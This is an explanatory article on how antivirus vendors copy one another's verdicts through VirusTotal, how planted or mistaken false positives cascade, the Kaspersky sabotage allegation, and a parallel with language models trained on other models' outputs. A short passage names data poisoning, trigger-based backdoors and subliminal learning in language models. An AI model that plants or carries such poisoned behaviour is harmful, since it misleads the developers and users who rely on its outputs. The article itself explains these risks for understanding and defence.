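# How false labels spread: antivirus vendors copying one another's verdicts, and language models trained on other models' outputs

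## Antivirus verdicts, shared scanning services and training on model outputs

Antivirus software examines the files on a computer and blocks the malicious ones. Its makers can see one another's results through shared scanning services, the best known of which is VirusTotal, and some have adopted a rival's result without examining the file themselves. Similarly, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now often train a new model on text or labels that another model produced. In both cases, one system's mistakes can spread to others, and so can material that someone planted on purpose.

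### How an engine reaches a verdict

The engine is the part of an antivirus product that decides whether a file is malicious. A verdict is one engine's decision about one file, often with a name for the malware, such as I-Worm.Allaple.gen. Most products combine several methods for reaching verdicts.

In the simplest method, the engine computes a file's hash and looks for it in a list of known malware. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the file's contents, however long they are, and two different files almost never have the same one. In ClamAV, a free open-source engine, an entry in such a list holds the hash, the file's size and a name. Anyone can create an entry with a single command, without understanding what the file does, so this is the easiest kind of verdict to copy. According to ClamAV's *File hash signatures*, the match fails if even one byte of the file changes.

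A pattern signature tolerates more change. Cisco, which maintains ClamAV's signatures, describes it as a fragment of the malware's body written in hexadecimal. An analyst can add wildcards, which are positions that match any value. The engine searches each file for the fragment, so one signature can catch a family of related programs, as well as any harmless program that contains the fragment.

Heuristics are rules that flag files for suspicious traits rather than for matching known malware. A rule might flag a program that arrives compressed, unpacks itself in memory and then alters system files. Some engines check for such behaviour by running the file in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, before it can run on the real machine. In *AntiViruses under the Microscope*, Botacin, Domingues and colleagues (2022) examined how ten popular Windows products work and found a sandbox component in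 Avast's. They concluded, however, that most detection still comes from static checks, which inspect a file without running it.

Machine learning replaces the hand-written rule with a score. Engineers train a model on files already labelled malicious or harmless, and the model estimates how likely a new file is to be malicious. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes one case. At 12:46 a.m. on February 3, 2018, a new variant of Emotet, a program that steals banking details, reached a customer in North Carolina. The engine simulated running the file, and a small model of 20 decision trees on the customer's computer scored the sequence of instructions as probably malicious. The product sent a description of the file to Microsoft's servers, where about 30 larger models ran in parallel. At least nine classified it as malware, and the servers sent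 back an instruction to block it. These first verdicts used the generic names Fuerboos and Fuery. The servers labelled the file Emotet only after they had received all of it and analysed it with a further set of models.

That exchange with the servers is a cloud lookup. According to Microsoft's documentation for the same product, now called Microsoft Defender Antivirus, the computer first sends metadata, such as hashes, file properties and the address a download came from. If the servers cannot reach a verdict from the metadata, they can request the file itself. A verdict can therefore depend on information that was never on the user's computer, and it can change without an update to the software there.

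### What a false positive costs

A false positive is a harmless file that an engine flags as malicious. According to *Guidelines to False Positive Testing* (2016), published by the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body that advises on antivirus testing, a serious false positive can have far worse consequences than a missed piece of malware, and customers remember it for longer. The harm depends largely on the file. Quarantining a component Windows needs in order to start can leave a computer unable to boot until somebody repairs it offline, while a false alarm on Notepad is a nuisance. False positives also hurt the maker of the flagged program, because its customers see a warning when they try to install it.

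Heuristics and behaviour checks catch malware that no list contains yet, but according to AMTSO they have also made false positives much more likely. A vendor that wants fewer false positives has to miss more malware or find other evidence about the file, and other vendors' verdicts are an obvious source.

### What a multi-scanner aggregator does

A multi-scanner aggregator runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines and shows all their verdicts. VirusTotal, which began in 2004 and now belongs to Google, is the most popular. Anyone can submit a file through the website, a browser extension or a script. Zhu, Shi and colleagues explain in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* that vendors either give VirusTotal a copy of their engine to run or accept files on their own servers. The submitter receives a report with the verdicts of more than 70 engines.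 According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the basic results also go to the companies whose engines took part, which use them to improve their products, and paying customers can get the file itself.

The largest flow runs through a paid feed, which van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues recorded for a year (*A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, 2022). Subscribers received a report on every submission and could download any file from the previous seven days. Users can pay for a private scan to keep a file to themselves, but according to VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* the result contains no antivirus verdicts, so users who want verdicts from the service have to share the file.

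VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) describes the service's original arrangement, in which users got reports and antivirus companies got new malware samples, and adds a condition. From then on, a scanning company could receive other engines' verdicts through VirusTotal's programming interface only if its own engine appeared on the public site. VirusTotal (2025) reaffirmed the policy in October 2025, when it introduced price tiers that exclude security vendors who contribute no detections. The condition stops companies from using others' verdicts without contributing their own. It also means that when a vendor copies a verdict, the copy goes back into the shared pool and looks like a new verdict.

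Under VirusTotal's 2016 rules, antivirus vendors "should not copy the signatures generated by other vendors" without scrutiny of their own. Vendors can still use rivals' verdicts as a lead, which can help them analyze a file. Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, gave an example on its research blog, Securelist, of a suspicious file that ten vendors detect as a Trojan downloader, a program that fetches further malware. An analyst can use those ten verdicts to decide where to start.

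Analysts need the help because more files arrive each day than any staff could examine by hand. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports that the company detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day, 7% more than the year before. In late 2021, VirusTotal's feed carried about a million previously unknown files a day, roughly half of which no engine flagged.

No single vendor sees all malware. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared a month of the feed with records from tens of millions of devices owned by customers of one large security company. The company's engine raised alerts on 1.9 million malicious files, while the feed contained 14.8 million files that at least four engines had flagged. The two counts are not quite comparable, and the second assumes that four detections make a file malware, which is a weaker test if some of the four were copies. Even so, a gap of nearly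 eight to one is a strong reason to subscribe to the feed. Reuters reported in 2015 that the growing volume of malware had led companies to license one another's engines, swap samples and send suspicious files to aggregators, and that this openness also let them borrow heavily from each other's work. Borrowing protects users sooner when the verdict is right, but it makes more of them lose a harmless file when the verdict is wrong.

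On October 18, 2025, VirusTotal received 9,981 Mac programs that were new to it, and its engines flagged 67 of them. In a post promoting its own language-model tool for analysing code, VirusTotal (2025) reported that manual review found 30 of the 67 to be false positives from a single engine, Microsoft's. A vendor that copied every detection that day would have blocked at least 30 harmless programs because of one engine's errors.

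### Why ground truth is scarce

Manual review of that kind can establish ground truth, meaning what a file really is, determined without relying on the labels under test. Zhu and colleagues needed ground truth to check the accuracy of 65 engines. They took four known pieces of ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) and disguised them with two software tools to make 120 files that VirusTotal had never scanned. They then ran each file in a virtual machine to confirm that it still did its damage. For harmless files, they built 156 programs from open-source projects and disguised two more programs to make another 80. This gave them 356 files with ground truth, alongside a main collection of 14,423 files for which they had only verdicts.

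Most people who need labels for millions of files cannot work like this. Botacin and colleagues collected nine million Windows samples and confirmed that they were malicious by submitting them to VirusTotal, although in the same paper they criticise researchers who treat the number of detections as a measure of confidence. The shortcut probably did little harm in their study of how antivirus products behave, but it would do more in a study of whether the engines are right.

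Some files also have no single correct verdict. In AMTSO's example, the same remote-access program is legitimate if the computer's owner installed it and unwanted if malware installed it secretly.

### How one language model trains another

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which training adjusts. Large models have billions of them. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. At each position the model assigns some probability *p* to the token that actually follows, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty −log *p*. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is close to one and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. It doesn't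 depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence trains the model in the same way as a true one.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To make it a useful assistant, developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. They may also have the model write its own answers and reward the ones that score well. People can write the examples and score the answers, but another model can do both faster and at lower cost.

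When one model produces training data for another, the first is the teacher and the second the student. Distillation is training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs. A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student to match its probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token the teacher chooses. If the developer has only the teacher's text, the student is trained to predict that text, with the same penalty as in pretraining. Developers usually distill models to save money, because a small student costs much less to run and can come close to a large teacher on a chosen range of tasks.

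Synthetic data is a broader term for any training data that a model or other program generates, whether text, labels or scores. Developers create much of it deliberately, but some enters pretraining data unintentionally through web pages that models wrote.

Data poisoning is the alteration of training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. VirusTotal (2025) named both among the risks of the AI supply chain when its scan results began to appear on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Scanning a file for malicious code can miss both. Reading the training data may not reveal them either, because a model trained on another model's outputs can acquire a trait from that model even when the outputs have no visible connection to the trait, an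 effect known as subliminal learning.

### One false label in each channel

Suppose a small firm releases an invoicing program with a compressed installer. Vendor A's engine flags it because much of the malware in A's training data also came in compressed installers. A customer uploads the file to VirusTotal, and the report shows one detection. Vendor B receives the file and the report through the feed, and a script adds the file's hash to B's list, so B's engine now flags the program too. Vendor C's script adds files that two vendors have flagged, so C also flags it. If A later corrects its mistake, the entries at B and C remain. VirusTotal cannot remove them because it issues no verdicts of its own, and its *I am experiencing a false positive* directs the firm to each vendor separately. According to an overview paper from VirusTotal, small publishers may not get those vendors' immediate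 attention.

Suppose a developer has a teacher model write a hundred thousand questions and answers about history, and one answer gives the wrong year for a treaty. The developer trains a student model on the set, which makes the student more likely to give the wrong year. People who use the student post its answers online. A second developer, gathering web text for pretraining, collects several pages that repeat the error. The pages have different addresses and wording, but the wrong year in all of them came from the teacher. Once the second developer trains a model on this text, the error is in the model's weights, mixed with everything else, and can't be deleted like an entry on a list. Removing the pages afterwards doesn't correct the model unless the developer also trains it again.

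Vendor C and the second developer both need to know how many of the sources that agree have checked for themselves, because that determines how strong the evidence is. Suppose that three engines each flag one harmless file in a hundred and that their mistakes are unrelated. All three will flag only one harmless file in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), so three detections are strong evidence of malware. If two of the engines copy the third, all three will flag one harmless file in a hundred, and three detections are no stronger evidence than one.

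Copying is only one way for sources to lose their independence. Many antivirus products run an engine licensed from the same maker, and Botacin and colleagues point out that repeated detections from a shared engine add no information about the file. Engines built by different firms can also make the same mistake if they all treat compressed installers as suspicious. Two language models trained on the same web pages can share an error even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. All these cases may produce the same number of matching answers, so to isolate copying, a tester has to plant a label that no real examination would produce and see where it turns up, as Kaspersky and a German computer magazine did with harmless files.

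## How one false detection becomes many

A planted false label spreads to other vendors the same way an honest mistake does, starting with the aggregator's rule for passing files on. *Large scale malware collection*, by Canto, Dacier and colleagues, describes the rule VirusTotal followed in 2008, when it ran 36 engines. VirusTotal sent a vendor any file that at least one other engine had flagged and the vendor's own engine had not. So when a single engine flagged a harmless file, VirusTotal sent it to the vendors whose engines had correctly not flagged it.

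Vendors could ask for a narrower selection. Some took only files that a minimum number of engines had flagged, and others took only files that every engine on a chosen list had flagged. Under the general rule, some vendors received as many as 10,000 files a day, far too many to examine by hand.

In *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning* (2011), David Harley, who worked with the Slovak antivirus company ESET, and Julio Canto of VirusTotal describe a careful way to sort incoming files. A laboratory may scan the files with its competitors' products, then analyze more closely, possibly by hand, those that more than one product flags. Copying begins when a vendor skips this analysis and relies on its competitors' verdicts. Its system writes a signature and sends it to customers in the next update. VirusTotal installs the update too, so its next report on the file shows one more detection, which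 may persuade another vendor to flag the file.

In the spring of 2010, the Spanish vendor Panda Security recorded this happening to one of its own files. PandaCloudTestFile.exe was a harmless file that let customers test whether Panda's products could reach its servers, which Panda had set to flag the file. At first only Panda and Symantec flagged it, Symantec because the file was rare. On March 20, Kaspersky's engine labeled it Backdoor.Win32.Bredolab.djl, a variant of a real malware family. Six more engines flagged it by the end of March, eight more in April and eight in May.

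The names the engines gave the file are the best evidence of copying. The file had no connection with Bredolab, yet 14 of those 22 engines called it Bredolab, and Fortinet and Quick Heal also used Kaspersky's variant letters, DJL. Fewer than 22 vendors were involved, because Panda's list includes three McAfee engines and two from Trend Micro. Kaspersky had removed its signature by June 3, but a reader who rescanned the file afterwards commented under Panda's post that 18 vendors still flagged it.

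### A cascade among ten engines

In this invented example, the spread of a false detection depends heavily on the least careful vendors. Ten vendors' engines scan a harmless file, and one flags it, by mistake or on purpose. Once enough engines flag the file, seven of the other vendors copy the verdict without checking it. Two of the seven need only one detection, and the other five need two, three, four, six and eight respectively. The last two vendors never copy verdicts.

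| Round | Vendors that adopt the verdict | Engines flagging the file |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None; the first engine flags the file | 1 |
| 1 | The two that need one detection | 3 |
| 2 | Those that need two and three | 5 |
| 3 | The one that needs four | 6 |
| 4 | The one that needs six | 7 |

The vendor that needs eight detections finds only seven, so the cascade stops. Anyone who looks up the file now sees seven detections out of ten, although six of them are copies.

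Now suppose that the two vendors that need only one detection check the file themselves and find it harmless. The count stays at one, which is too low for any other vendor to copy the detection. If only one of the two checks, the count still climbs to five. A vendor that waits for four detections as a precaution gains no protection when three of them were copied.

Withdrawing the original verdict doesn't undo the cascade, even if every vendor recounts detections daily and drops its signature when too few other engines flag the file. After the first engine withdraws, the vendor that needs six other detections finds only five and drops its signature. The remaining five vendors each still find four other detections, which is enough for all of them, so they keep flagging a file that none of them has examined.

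One independent mistake can also make a false detection spread to more vendors. If one of the two vendors that never copy flags the file because of its own heuristic, the number of vendors flagging it rises from two to nine.

### Why a vendor would copy

Copying saves work, but it also exposes a vendor to other companies' false positives. Kaspersky said vendors accepted this risk because of the way magazines and laboratories tested antivirus products. In the static tests common at the time, a tester had each product scan a large collection of files, without running any of them, and counted how many it flagged. For its *File Detection Test February 2010* (2010), the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives tested 20 products on 1,224,732 samples, and their scores ranged from 81.8% to 99.6%. Third and fourth place were 0.1 percentage points apart, or about 1,200 files. AV-Comparatives put the remaining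 error in its percentages at less than 0.2 points, so a small number of wrongly included files could have changed the order.

According to Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, most testers could verify only some of their samples. They classified the rest by where the files came from and how many scanners flagged them. A harmless file that enough engines flagged could therefore enter a test as malware, and a product that correctly did not flag it would lose points. In *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), on the company blog WeLiveSecurity, ESET's research team mentioned a test that counted a file as malicious if four or more scanners detected it. Under that rule, if three engines flag a harmless file and a fourth vendor copies them, the test counts the file as malware.

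False positives could also hurt a product's test results. AV-Comparatives scanned a separate set of clean files and gave lower awards to products with more than 15 false alarms. One product, K7, had 193. But a copied false positive counted against a vendor only if the file was in the clean set, and an obscure program from a small publisher probably wasn't. Most of the harm from copying a verdict like that fell on the vendor's customers and the publisher.

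Users also compared products this way. Securelist describes the same effect on VirusTotal, where users who see several false detections think worse of the products that report nothing. In a comment under Panda's post, a reader named Mike, who said he had worked at ESET, recalled Kaspersky mislabelling UPACK, a harmless tool for compressing programs, as the Skynet worm. By his account, every vendor followed within a day or two, and ESET then received complaints that it was missing the worm. "Every vendor" is probably an exaggeration, but better tests would not have removed the pressure from such complaints.

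Kaspersky wanted magazines to pay for dynamic tests, in which a tester runs each sample on a protected computer and records whether the product stops it. These tests cost much more, and Harley and Canto thought it impractical to run one on two million samples. The magazines that commissioned tests wanted large collections and quick results. ESET's researchers partly disagreed about the cause of the problem. They blamed the use of unvalidated samples, and argued that a good static test was still better than a bad dynamic one. Magnus Kalkuhl of Kaspersky and Harley later resolved most of this disagreement in a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*. They recommended dynamic tests on small sets of properly validated samples, and agreed that multi-scanners were useful to people who understood their limits.

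### Three experiments with harmless files

In the first experiment, a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. That was probably about half of VirusTotal's scanners, since it had 36 in 2008 and 43 in 2011. Representatives of several vendors heard the results at a security conference in October 2009 and agreed that the industry needed a solution.

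Kaspersky then repeated the experiment with more files for a press tour in Moscow. It created 20 clean files, added a fake detection for ten of them and uploaded all 20 again over the next few days. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten files that had fake detections, and as many as 14 companies flagged the same file. Kaspersky gave the files to the visiting journalists so they could check for themselves.

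Later press accounts merged the two experiments. Reuters, in a 2015 story carried by Lincoln Daily News, wrote that Kaspersky had created ten harmless files. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), security journalist Brian Krebs's site, credited the ten files to the magazine. Both accounts left out the ten files that Kaspersky did not flag, which may have been the most informative part of the experiment.

The ten files Kaspersky did not flag could have served as controls. If Kaspersky built all 20 files alike and picked at random which ten to flag, its verdict was the only systematic difference between the two groups. A heuristic triggered by the way the files were built would have flagged both groups about equally. If, for example, other companies flagged the average seeded file eight times and the average unseeded file three times, Kaspersky's verdict would account for about five of the eight detections.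 But Securelist reports no result for the unseeded files. If no other company flagged them, the case for copying is much stronger than the published figures suggest, but if many did, most of the apparent copying had another cause.

The seeded files could also have caused false detections of the controls. ESET's researchers passed on a report by the journalist Larry Seltzer that at least two products later flagged a trivial "hello world" program built with the same compiler and settings. They wondered whether a vendor had written a heuristic for that compiler in response to Kaspersky's files. Such a heuristic would have flagged the controls too, so comparing them with the seeded files would have understated the effect of the seeding.

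Kaspersky conceded in the same post that aggressive heuristics probably explained some of the false detections, though it thought multi-scanning had "obviously influenced" others. The figure of 14 is therefore an uncertain measure of copying. It is also the highest count for any one file. According to ESET, which was not among the companies caught, several vendors detected only one or two of the files, and at least one company's online scanner rated all of them only suspicious. Products that ran Kaspersky's engine under licence would have flagged the seeded files without anyone looking at VirusTotal. A count from the first day would have helped, because heuristics can flag a file before other vendors have had time to copy the verdict. The experiment is reasonable evidence that some vendors copied Kaspersky, but without that count it can't show how many.

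In 2015, Boris Sharov, chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, told KrebsOnSecurity about an experiment Dr.Web had run more than three years earlier. The company slightly modified two clean files and sent them to a testing laboratory, explaining that they were harmless. The laboratory quickly replied that seven antivirus products flagged them. A week later, half the products did, although Dr.Web had never flagged the files itself.

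The first seven detections were presumably other vendors' own mistakes, perhaps from heuristics that flag altered copies of known programs. If the rest were copied, a false label can spread without anyone deliberately planting the first one. But several vendors with similar heuristics could have flagged the same two files independently in the same week, and Dr.Web had no comparison files to rule that out. The account also comes only from Sharov, who was criticising his competitors. Panda's test file is better evidence than either Russian company's experiment, because heuristics working independently would be unlikely to produce the name Bredolab so many times.

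### Sharing the work or living off it

Vendors had good reasons to trust one another. In *What's the deal with next gen*, written for the Finnish vendor F-Secure, Patel (2016) calls their exchange of samples and knowledge "coopetition". Some readers of the KrebsOnSecurity article thought this cooperation included copying verdicts. Kurt Wismer argued in the comments that files a competitor has already classified are the least likely to be misclassified. He wrote that when companies work together, each classifies some of the samples, and requiring everyone to check everything duplicates the work. Another commenter, Robert, thought a company that refused to accept others' findings would have to let more malware through.

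They are right that no vendor can analyse everything. But dividing the work succeeds only if someone does each part, and a vendor that follows the majority on VirusTotal may be relying on an analysis nobody did. Trust can be misplaced even when vendors exchange samples directly. Pedro Bustamante, who wrote Panda's post, recalled receiving a batch of files that were all supposed to be the Conficker worm, but one was not.

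ESET offered a more limited defence. It said a vendor might briefly flag a file because other vendors had, then remove the detection after manual analysis, so a VirusTotal report from one moment could make the vendor look worse than it was. This practice protects customers quickly and should limit the harm if the verdict is wrong. But other vendors can copy the temporary verdict before an analyst checks the file, and in the ten-engine example their copies outlast the original.

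An easier safeguard is to compare each suspicious file with a collection of programs known to be harmless. Sharov said a good vendor does this routinely, but admitted that no company can collect every clean file. The check would probably have failed in all three experiments, because the testers had just created or modified the files. It would work much better for widely used files, such as Windows components.

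ESET and Panda thought Kaspersky's demonstration had pointed journalists towards the wrong story. ESET objected to Kaspersky giving reporters the files and encouraging them to look for copycats on VirusTotal, which was not designed for such comparisons. In July 2010, ESET's Harley wrote in WeLiveSecurity's *False positives and apportioning blame* that false positives were almost inevitable given the volume of malware. Vendors rarely exploited a competitor's false positive, he added, because sooner or later they would have one too. Panda's Bustamante also called false positives an industry-wide problem. He accepted that vendors had reason to complain when others copied their signatures, but said they should also take care not to start false rumours themselves.

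Kaspersky had admitted that its engine sometimes flagged files because of multi-scanner results, and its record on false positives was uneven. AV-Comparatives found five false alarms in Kaspersky's product in February 2010, and its *False Alarm Test August 2010* (2010) reported 46. Those numbers don't show where the errors came from, but other vendors had good reason not to treat a Kaspersky verdict as proof that a file was malicious.

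By 2016 the company was complaining less about tests and more about money. In *Darwinism in IT Security, Pt. 3*, its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, attacked "parasites" that paid for automated access to VirusTotal, copied other companies' verdicts, sometimes including their distinctive detection names, and sold the result as their own technology. He reproduced marketing material for two products. One was openly described as using VirusTotal for detection, and the other as analysing a file's behaviour and then checking VirusTotal before giving its answer. He conceded that the practice was legal and welcomed the access rules that VirusTotal had introduced that May.

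He was writing about his competitors. His second example is also ambiguous, because a product can use VirusTotal as one source of evidence without simply repeating its verdicts. The economic argument is stronger than the examples. Analysts are expensive and a subscription is comparatively cheap, so if customers can't tell a company that copies from one that investigates, the first can undercut the second. As more companies copy, fewer investigate, and each additional detection on VirusTotal is weaker evidence about the file. Copying could then make false labels more common even if every copier picked its sources sensibly.

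### UltraAV and the copying complaint in 2025

The argument resumed when Kaspersky's customers in the United States were moved to UltraAV, a little-known product distributed by the Pango Group that uses scanning technology from Max Secure Software. Eddy Willems, a security specialist for more than 35 years, had never heard of UltraAV and tested how it detected malware. He described the test to the journalist Byron Acohido in September 2025 (Acohido, in *Is your antivirus catching fresh threats*).

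Willems started with real malware that UltraAV already detected. He made two sets of copies, changing one byte in each copy and using a different byte for each set. This altered the hash but not the behaviour. At first, UltraAV detected none of the copies. He uploaded five files from the first set to VirusTotal, using a separate computer with no antivirus software, and scanned both sets every day. UltraAV flagged three of the five on the fourth day and the other two on the fifth. It flagged none of the copies he had kept off VirusTotal.

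Willems could therefore compare uploaded files with withheld ones, which Securelist never reported doing. The two sets behaved identically, so the upload is by far the most likely cause of the new detections. UltraAV did not flag the withheld copies, which also suggests that it had added signatures for five exact files without finding a feature that would identify the rest. But VirusTotal shares files as well as verdicts, so UltraAV's supplier could have obtained the five samples and analysed them itself. Since the samples really were malicious, it would have reached the right answer whether it copied the verdicts or analysed the files.

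A test with harmless files could distinguish the two explanations. A tester could have one cooperating vendor flag some clean files, upload those to VirusTotal along with similar files that no engine flags, and keep a third group off the site. A product that flagged only the first group would almost certainly be following the planted verdict. Willems has no such result for UltraAV. By his account, the company did not dispute his findings and replied that it hoped he would recognise them as "actually a positive for consumers". Detecting the five malicious files did benefit consumers, but some got the protection only after four or five days. A signature that recognised the altered copies would have protected them at once.

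Willems suspected that other vendors were doing the same thing more quietly, and AV-Comparatives had seen signs of it. Its *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) lists excuses that a few vendors gave when told they had flagged a clean file. One was that the file must be malware because other vendors detected it on a multi-scanning service. AV-Comparatives rejected the excuse and called it "copycat behaviour we increasingly observe, unfortunately". It gave no figures, so the trend is an experienced tester's impression.

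The detections in the same test show why such a trend is hard to confirm from outside. Avira, F-Secure and TotalAV had the same 45 false alarms under the same names, as products that share an engine might. The false alarms on Eosmsg, a harmless package, are harder to explain. Kaspersky's product called it Dynara, Malwarebytes' called it Trojan.Crypt, and Avast, K7, Avira and McAfee used generic names or codes. In 2010 the repeated name Bredolab exposed the copying, but these names have too little in common to show whether one vendor followed another or several engines made the same mistake.

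## The allegation that Kaspersky sabotaged its rivals

Kaspersky ran its 2010 experiment openly, with files that nobody needed. In August 2015, two former employees told Reuters that the company had also secretly tricked rival antivirus products into deleting or disabling important files on customers' computers. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. Both asked for anonymity and said they belonged to a small group that knew about the operation.

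By their account, the sabotage continued on and off for more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. Company researchers spent weeks or months at a time on it, mainly taking competitors' detection software apart to learn how to fool it. Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks himself, they said, partly to punish smaller companies that he believed were imitating his product. "Eugene considered this stealing," one of the two said. They said the company also wanted market share, and stepped up the sabotage when its public complaints about copying changed little.

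The wish to punish small imitators doesn't fit the named targets very well. Microsoft was a large company, and Avast had the largest market share in many European and South American countries. The former employees said Kaspersky chose Microsoft because many smaller companies followed Microsoft's detections, so a mistake planted there could also reach the imitators. Reuters gives no such reason for AVG or Avast, where market share seems the likelier motive. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, so outsiders had no particular file or date to check.

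### Copying a verdict and writing too broad a rule

In the 2010 experiment, Kaspersky flagged harmless files and other vendors apparently adopted its verdicts. The former employees described a different technique, in which engineers took a program found on many computers, put bad code into a copy and sent the copy anonymously to VirusTotal. A rival's engine would flag the altered copy, and if the copy was similar enough to the original, the rival's product might start blocking the genuine program too. This can happen even if the rival never looks at other vendors' verdicts.

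Whether a vendor ends up blocking the genuine file depends on how it writes its rule. Suppose a printer driver consists of 100 blocks of code and someone adds two malicious blocks to a copy. A vendor that lists the altered copy's hash will block only that copy. A pattern taken from the added blocks will also catch other files that contain them, but not the genuine driver. A pattern taken from the original 100 blocks will catch the genuine driver on every customer's computer. A system that picked one of the 102 blocks at random would make that mistake 98% of the time.

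Real systems choose what to match more carefully, though not always well. In *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2016) worked out which parts of malicious files four commercial products were matching, without access to the products' internals. Several of the patterns were text strings or traces of compression tools that had little to do with what the malware did. A harmless program can easily contain the same strings and traces.

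Altered files also weaken the remedy that Kaspersky and Dr.Web urged on copiers, examining every file themselves. A vendor that examines a harmless file can see that it is harmless and ignore a false verdict from elsewhere. But if the file contains working malware, the vendor will correctly find it malicious. The mistake comes afterwards, when the vendor writes a detection rule that also matches clean programs. The vendor can catch this mistake by testing the rule on clean programs before sending it to customers.

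### What Microsoft, Avast and AVG found

Microsoft's incident is the best documented. Jia and Batchelder (2013), who worked there, report that the company's automated systems issued three wrong detections on March 7, 2013, affecting hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. Dennis Batchelder, its antimalware research director, later told Reuters that many customers had called because the product had quarantined printer code. He needed about six hours to find that the code closely resembled a file Microsoft had previously ruled malicious, which someone had made by altering a legitimate file.

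The altered files had begun to arrive only a day before the false alarms. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), a conference presentation that October, reports about 300 altered clean files between March 6 and April 12. It also reports about 2,000 junk files made to look malicious, seen from April 29. Reuters wrote that Batchelder's team eventually found thousands of good files altered to look bad, but that figure probably combines the two groups.

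Reuters also described the insertion in the printer file as "bad code", but according to the researchers' own summary, the files contained fragments of the detection patterns that Microsoft and other vendors used. Such a fragment can trigger a detection without doing any harm, so many of the altered files may have been harmless. A patient analyst might have noticed this, but Microsoft's automation classified the files as disguised malware and generated a signature that matched the clean code.

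Copying then spread the damage. Many vendors passed the files on and added detections for them, and Batchelder and Jia list a partner's false positive caused by a copied signature. Two of the planted files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a German testing laboratory, because vendors had given them to aggregators, which shared them with testers. One altered file can therefore cause both kinds of error, an over-broad rule at the first vendor and a copied verdict at the next.

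Batchelder and Jia assumed that the sender was looking for weaknesses in Microsoft's automation and signatures. They described a deliberate attack on a chosen program as a likely next step. They searched the previous three months for signs of such an attack and found six suspicious events, but nothing conclusive. If they were right, the printer incident may have been a side effect of this testing. Both a malware writer and a rival preparing an attack would have good reason to study a detection system this way, and the former employees said that most of the work consisted of such study.

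Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case. Microsoft was unlikely to supply any, because Batchelder had told his team not to look for the sender. He thought identifying the sender mattered less than fixing the weakness the files had exposed, which was that the industry's systems were "based on trust". He declined to comment on any role Kaspersky might have played.

Avast's employees found a large range of altered network drivers, duplicated for different language versions. Whoever made them had evidently worked systematically. Ondrej Vlcek, the chief operating officer, suspected well-equipped malware writers who "wanted to have some fun" at the industry's expense. The published account doesn't include dates or numbers, such as how many of Avast's customers lost a working driver.

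Yuval Ben-Itzhak, AVG's former chief technology officer, said the company received the bad samples in waves, usually four a year for about four years. The last wave came at the beginning of 2013. The waves stopped after AVG installed special filters and improved its engine. The sender may have stopped because the files no longer worked, or for some other reason.

These years match the alleged peak of Kaspersky's campaign almost exactly. The match would support the accusers if they had given Reuters their dates without knowing AVG's, but Reuters doesn't report when it interviewed them or what they already knew. Microsoft's files arrived after AVG's last wave, so one attacker may have moved from AVG to Microsoft, or each company may have had a different one. Batchelder, Vlcek and Ben-Itzhak spoke to Reuters in April 2015, four months before it published the accusation, and none of them named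 Kaspersky in the remarks it printed.

### Kaspersky's denial and its own false positives

Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied on the day of the report that it had never conducted a secret campaign to trick competitors into false positives. It called such actions "unethical, dishonest and illegal" and the accusations "meritless and simply false". It described the 2010 experiment as a one-time test, made public afterwards, with files that were of no use to anyone. The company depended on exchanging threat data with other vendors and said it worked hard to keep that exchange from being corrupted.

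Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, was blunter, calling the story "complete nonsense", a mixture of facts and fiction that Reuters had published without any evidence. He asked whether a business that had depended on trust for more than 18 years would do such a thing, and said journalists had been asking him since the late 1990s whether he wrote viruses himself.

He also said his company had been a victim. In November 2012, its products flagged three legitimate programs: the Steam game store's client, the Russian company Mail.ru's game center, and the Chinese company Tencent's messaging program, QQ. For several months before that, Kaspersky's laboratory had received slightly altered copies of these programs through VirusTotal and similar channels. Somebody had inserted malicious code exactly where an automated system would look for it. The laboratory judged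 the copies malicious and stored several dozen of them in its database.

Kaspersky's system raised no false alarms until the programs' owners released updates. It then compared the new versions with its malware database, found very similar altered copies there, and flagged the updates. The delay makes technical sense because a vendor can keep a list of the genuine versions it has already seen, but an update has a new hash and isn't on the list yet. Kaspersky said it then improved its algorithms, although altered files kept arriving through 2013.

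Customers would have noticed false alarms on programs this popular. The explanation for the alarms is harder to check, because the company is its only source. If it is true, at least one outsider was altering files in the way the former employees described, and someone other than Kaspersky could have attacked its rivals. But a company that had been attacked this way would have known the method in detail and could also have used it on others.

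In October 2013, during the Virus Bulletin security conference in Berlin, leading vendors met privately to compare incidents and work out who was responsible, but they didn't find out. Eugene Kaspersky wrote that participants considered two possible culprits, another antivirus vendor or a powerful unknown group adjusting its malware to escape detection. His mention of the first is slightly surprising, since his company told Reuters it believed no antivirus company had done it. The Register's *I've seen Kaspersky slap his staff with a walrus penis* (2015) includes a simpler account from some of those present, who said the prevailing opinion was that malware writers were responsible.

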